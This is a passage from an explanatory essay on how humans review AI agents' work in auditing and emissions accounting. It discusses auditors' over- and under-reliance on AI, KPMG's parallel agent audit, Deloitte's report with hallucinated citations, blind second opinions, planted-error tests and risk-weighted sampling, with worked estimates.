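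Auditors can also be too suspicious of AI. In experiments that the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, highly experienced auditors assessed an aggressive discount rate that a client's managers had proposed. A valuation specialist always advised that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how far the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who felt insecure about their own technology skills tended to give the advice less weight when it was based on AI, according to Gies Business (2026). Their distrust of the AI made them more likely to accept a rate that favored the client.

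Seniority seems to matter, as it did for the radiologists. According to Stanford GSB's account of field research by Choi and Xie, senior accountants step in when the software reports low confidence, while junior staff more often accept its output even when it is flagged as uncertain. This is a problem for review that relies on those flags, because firms usually give routine checking to junior staff.

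In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test their prediction that auditors who hand work to generative AI will be less motivated and will then show poorer judgment on later tasks. If they are right, reviewers who caught errors in a firm's first year with an agent might catch fewer in the third.

### KPMG's parallel audit

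KPMG gave agents a much larger job in a trial called Project Exponential, which it described in November 2026. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that more than 100 agents worked through every phase of an audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK companies. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work and drafted findings, while KPMG's staff carried out the normal audit. Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said the agents went deeper in several areas and asked "better questions".

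KPMG staff set the agents' objectives, supplied information from earlier audits, checked the work as it went along and signed off the results, according to Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. An auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. That favours human review, but a missing match is easier to notice than a confident match to the wrong regulation. The team also included two partners and a director, and each agent's work would get far less senior attention if KPMG used the system on thousands of audits.

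In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250 pilot* (Ingham, 2026), Burnet said that the AI audit agreed with the normal one "in most cases". She also said agents can test every transaction, whereas auditors have often tested a sample. Testing every transaction should find more problems, but somebody has to resolve them. If agents test a million transactions and query 0.5% of them, people will have 5,000 queries to resolve, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each.

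Agreement with the normal audit doesn't prove that the agents were right, because the human team may have missed things too. A parallel trial can still provide an estimate of how much both sides missed. Imagine that the human team finds 12 errors in a company's accounts, the agents find 10, and 6 of these are the same. The agents found half of the errors that the people found, so they probably found about half of all the errors there were:

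total errors ≈ (found by people × found by agents) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 errors, so about four remain. This calculation requires the two searches to be independent, but KPMG's weren't, because staff directed the agents and gave them information from previous audits. If both searches tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, they overlap more than independent searches would, so four would be a minimum.

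The method works only for errors that everyone would recognize once they saw them. If the agents object to a discount rate that the human team accepted, neither side's judgment can be used to grade the other's. KPMG could give such disagreements to outside auditors without telling them which side took which position, and publish how often the auditors preferred each side's position. Its plan to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits should produce enough cases to make this worthwhile.

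### The false references in Deloitte's report

Errors in a report by Deloitte Australia got past everyone who was supposed to check it. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, a review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers, and published it in July 2025.

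Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references after publication, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported them in August. One credited a law professor at his own university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. In early October the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

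The errors were easy to confirm, since anyone can check in a minute or two whether a book exists, but apparently nobody at the firm or the department did so before publication. Rudge knew the field well enough to be surprised, and he could read the report. Outsiders rarely see the thousands of matches behind a carbon footprint, so a company can't count on them to find its mistakes.

The publicity did not stop the same problem from happening elsewhere. *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an investigation found that a large share of the references in KPMG's own report on agentic AI were flawed.

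### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

The simplest way to stop an agent's answer from swaying a reviewer is to hide it until she has matched the material herself. She then compares her answer with the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have to decide first, and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked this way.

A blind second opinion takes the full ten minutes per item, and most of the disagreements won't be errors. Suppose that about 35% of items have several accepted answers, as in Watershed's test set, and that the reviewer prefers a different one from the agent's in 40% of those cases. A sample of 300 will then produce 42 harmless disagreements and about three real errors. For each disagreement, she therefore needs to check whether the agent's answer is defensible.

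Adding a second reader who can see the agent's answer is cheaper than getting a blind opinion from someone who can't, but less reliable. If two readers each catch 30% of errors independently, together they catch 51% (1 − 0.7²). But if both miss the same errors because neither knows the rule about contracts and grid averages, the second reader adds almost nothing. A blind opinion from someone who doesn't know the rule won't help either.

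Warnings and explanations require fewer resources. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about AI error reduced its influence on their decisions. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it is right, but they help when checking the output is much easier than doing the task. If an agent points to the word "recycled" on an invoice, a reviewer can check it in seconds, but she can't check a paragraph defending a 9% discount rate that quickly.

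### Planting errors

A firm can test its reviewers by adding known errors to the work they check and counting how many they find. In a project on AI-written research, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a language model to create 25 errors per paper and grade them as easy, medium or hard to find. The researchers then removed duplicates and errors that a reviewer had almost no chance of finding in the time allowed, and gave every reviewer the same corrupted paper.

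In accounting, the result could also correct a reviewer's estimate of the real error rate:

real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

A reviewer who finds 6 of 20 planted errors has a recognition rate of 30%. If she also finds 3 real errors, the batch probably contains about 10 real errors in total. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the firm planted only misread digits and she found 82% of them, it would estimate about 4 real errors, even if the real ones were the conceptual kind that people usually miss.

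Planting errors also lets reviewers know there is something to find, which should help when real errors are 55 hours apart. The firm has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before publishing anything. The method doesn't work for choices the rules permit, though a firm could still plant an unexplained switch of allocation method or a reason that doesn't fit the case.

### Putting the hours where they matter

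Random sampling spends as much time on a box of labels as on the company's largest purchase. For each item, an agent can calculate how far the total would move if somebody made a different defensible choice:

emissions at stake = quantity × (highest defensible factor − lowest defensible factor)

Suppose a company buys 50,000 kg of aluminium and can't tell whether it is primary or recycled. If the emission factors are 10 kg CO2e per kilogram for primary and 1 for recycled, the choice changes the estimate by 450,000 kg CO2e. For 200 kg of labels with possible factors of 3 and 2, the difference is only 200 kg CO2e, so the labels can keep the default factor. An experienced accountant should spend an afternoon on the aluminium and call the supplier, because juniors readily accept flagged output.

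Where experts disagree, this is the best use of most of the reviewer's time, but it relies on the agent to list the alternatives. If the agent has confidently matched a purchase to the wrong material, it may list none, and the calculation will show nothing at stake. Reviewers can find such mistakes only by checking items that look settled.

A reviewer with 100 hours could check 600 matches. She might spend two-thirds of the time on the 400 with the most emissions at stake, and the rest on blind checks of 200 random matches from the 30,000 the system rated high quality. Even if she found no errors among the 200, almost 450 of the 30,000 could be wrong, at the upper limit of 95% confidence. That limit would be higher if she might have missed errors in the matches she checked.
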